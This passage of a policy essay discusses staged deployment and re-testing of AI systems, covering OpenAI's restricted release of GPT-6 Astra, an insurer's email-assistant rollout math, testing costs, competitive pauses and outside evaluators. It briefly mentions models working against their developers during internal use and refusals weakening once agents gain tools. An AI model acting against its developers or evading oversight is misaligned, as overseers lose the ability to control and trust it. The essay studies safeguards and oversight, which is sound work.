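OpenAI used staged access with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal uses of the model that did not meet its stronger security requirements, and restricted network and tool access for the rest. OpenAI thus acted before it had shown that the model was over the threshold. Waiting for proof would have left the old safeguards in place when uncertainty was greatest.

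On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra reached the Critical level "with the right tools and access". OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests and that the company plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

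OpenAI can check its account records to see who has access to the less restricted version, but it has to test the model and its filters to find out whether the public version refuses attack requests. The experiments on agents show that refusals can weaken once a model has tools, so OpenAI would need to measure refusals in its coding agent as well as in ChatGPT, and again whenever either product gains a relevant tool.

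The insurer could stage its September upgrade in a similar way. Suppose the new assistant would address one email in 200 to the wrong person, and staff would have it handle 1,000 emails a week.

| First stage | Errors made per week | Wrong emails sent per week | Chance of seeing no error in four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends email for all staff | About 5 | About 5 | Almost zero |
| Sends email for 5% of staff | About 0.25 | About 0.25 | 37% |
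| Drafts email for all staff, who approve each one | About 5 | None, if staff notice every error | Almost zero |

The small pilot causes little harm, but it handles only 200 emails in four weeks. If 0.5% of emails contain such a mistake, the chance of seeing none in the pilot is 0.995^200 ≈ 37%, so the company could easily conclude that the assistant makes no such mistakes. Letting everyone use the assistant's drafts, but not letting it send them, produces as much evidence as a full launch with much less harm.

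Having employees approve each draft works less well over time, because those who have approved hundreds of correct drafts may stop checking the address. The drafts also provide no evidence about what the assistant does after it sends an email, such as how it handles a hostile reply. The company should test those situations in a mock mailbox before it allows the assistant to send without approval. It could then start by letting the assistant email only approved addresses.

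### Cost, delay and competition

Strict triggers add expense and delay work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stronger requirements for research environments caused significant costs and delays. Many workloads remained paused until the company had moved them to environments that met the new standard. The extra monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covered. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with their workloads until the training runs met the requirements, however long that took.

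A policy that required a full assessment for every change would soon stop working. The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most kinds of risk and test. A developer that added one tool a month and repeated the evaluations each time would spend 240 business days a year on them, nearly every working day. It would probably delay useful changes, including security fixes, or make the assessments superficial.

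Whether a test is worth its cost depends on how likely the change is to cause harm. Suppose that testing a new tool costs the insurer $20,000, including the delay, and would catch 80% of the faults that could lead to a $2 million data leak. The test pays for itself if the chance that the tool has introduced such a fault is greater than

20,000 / (0.8 × 2,000,000) = 1.25%

Correcting a spelling mistake on a menu is almost certainly below that level, and connecting a mailbox is very likely above it. Many changes are hard to place, and the evidence on system prompts suggests that engineers would often guess wrong. A first test that takes little effort, such as the insurer's comparison of its old and new settings, makes it easier to be cautious in these cases.

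Competition is a stronger objection for developers than for the insurer, because a company that pauses may lose customers to one that does not. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the overall risk is not meaningfully higher, say publicly what it is doing, and remain more protective than the other developer. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

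These clauses may be reasonable responses to a race, but a competitor's release of an agent does not make an old chat test better evidence about a company's own new agent. A company that goes ahead for competitive reasons should record that it accepted an unmeasured risk, and should not cite the old test as proof that the agent is safe.

Common rules would reduce the competitive pressure. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to require every developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing agreed capability thresholds. They said OpenAI's pause in September hurt it competitively, and that common standards would keep careful companies from being at a disadvantage. The proposal does not specify how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would play.

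OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also stays the same when a developer connects an unchanged model to a browser or a bank account. A threshold based mainly on perplexity would therefore trigger a new assessment for new models but not for new affordances, unless the other evaluations covered them.

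Another weakness of every policy in the table is that the company that wants to release a change also decides whether it needs a new test. Outside assessors can help. In November 2026, OpenAI gave Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, with a focus on training and internal use. Apollo's team of six will spend four months there and examine, among other things, whether models have tried to work against their developers during internal use. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. OpenAI's leadership also still makes the decisions, though outsiders can see them.

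The two levels of assessment in the EU Code offer the best answer to the problem of cost. If the first level is a short set of matched tests in the new setting, a developer can require it for every new affordance, scaffold, user group or model version. A full assessment would follow if those tests showed a change, or if the old justification depended on something that is no longer true in the new setting, such as the lack of an outgoing mailbox. In the second case, the developer should start the full assessment without waiting for a bad test result, since a short test can easily miss a rare failure.

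The rule should cover new models as well as new tools, since it would have required UK AISI to reconsider internet access before its July tests. The insurer can apply the rule with little more than a list of the assistant's tools, prompts and model version, and a colleague outside the project who must approve any change to the list before the change goes live.
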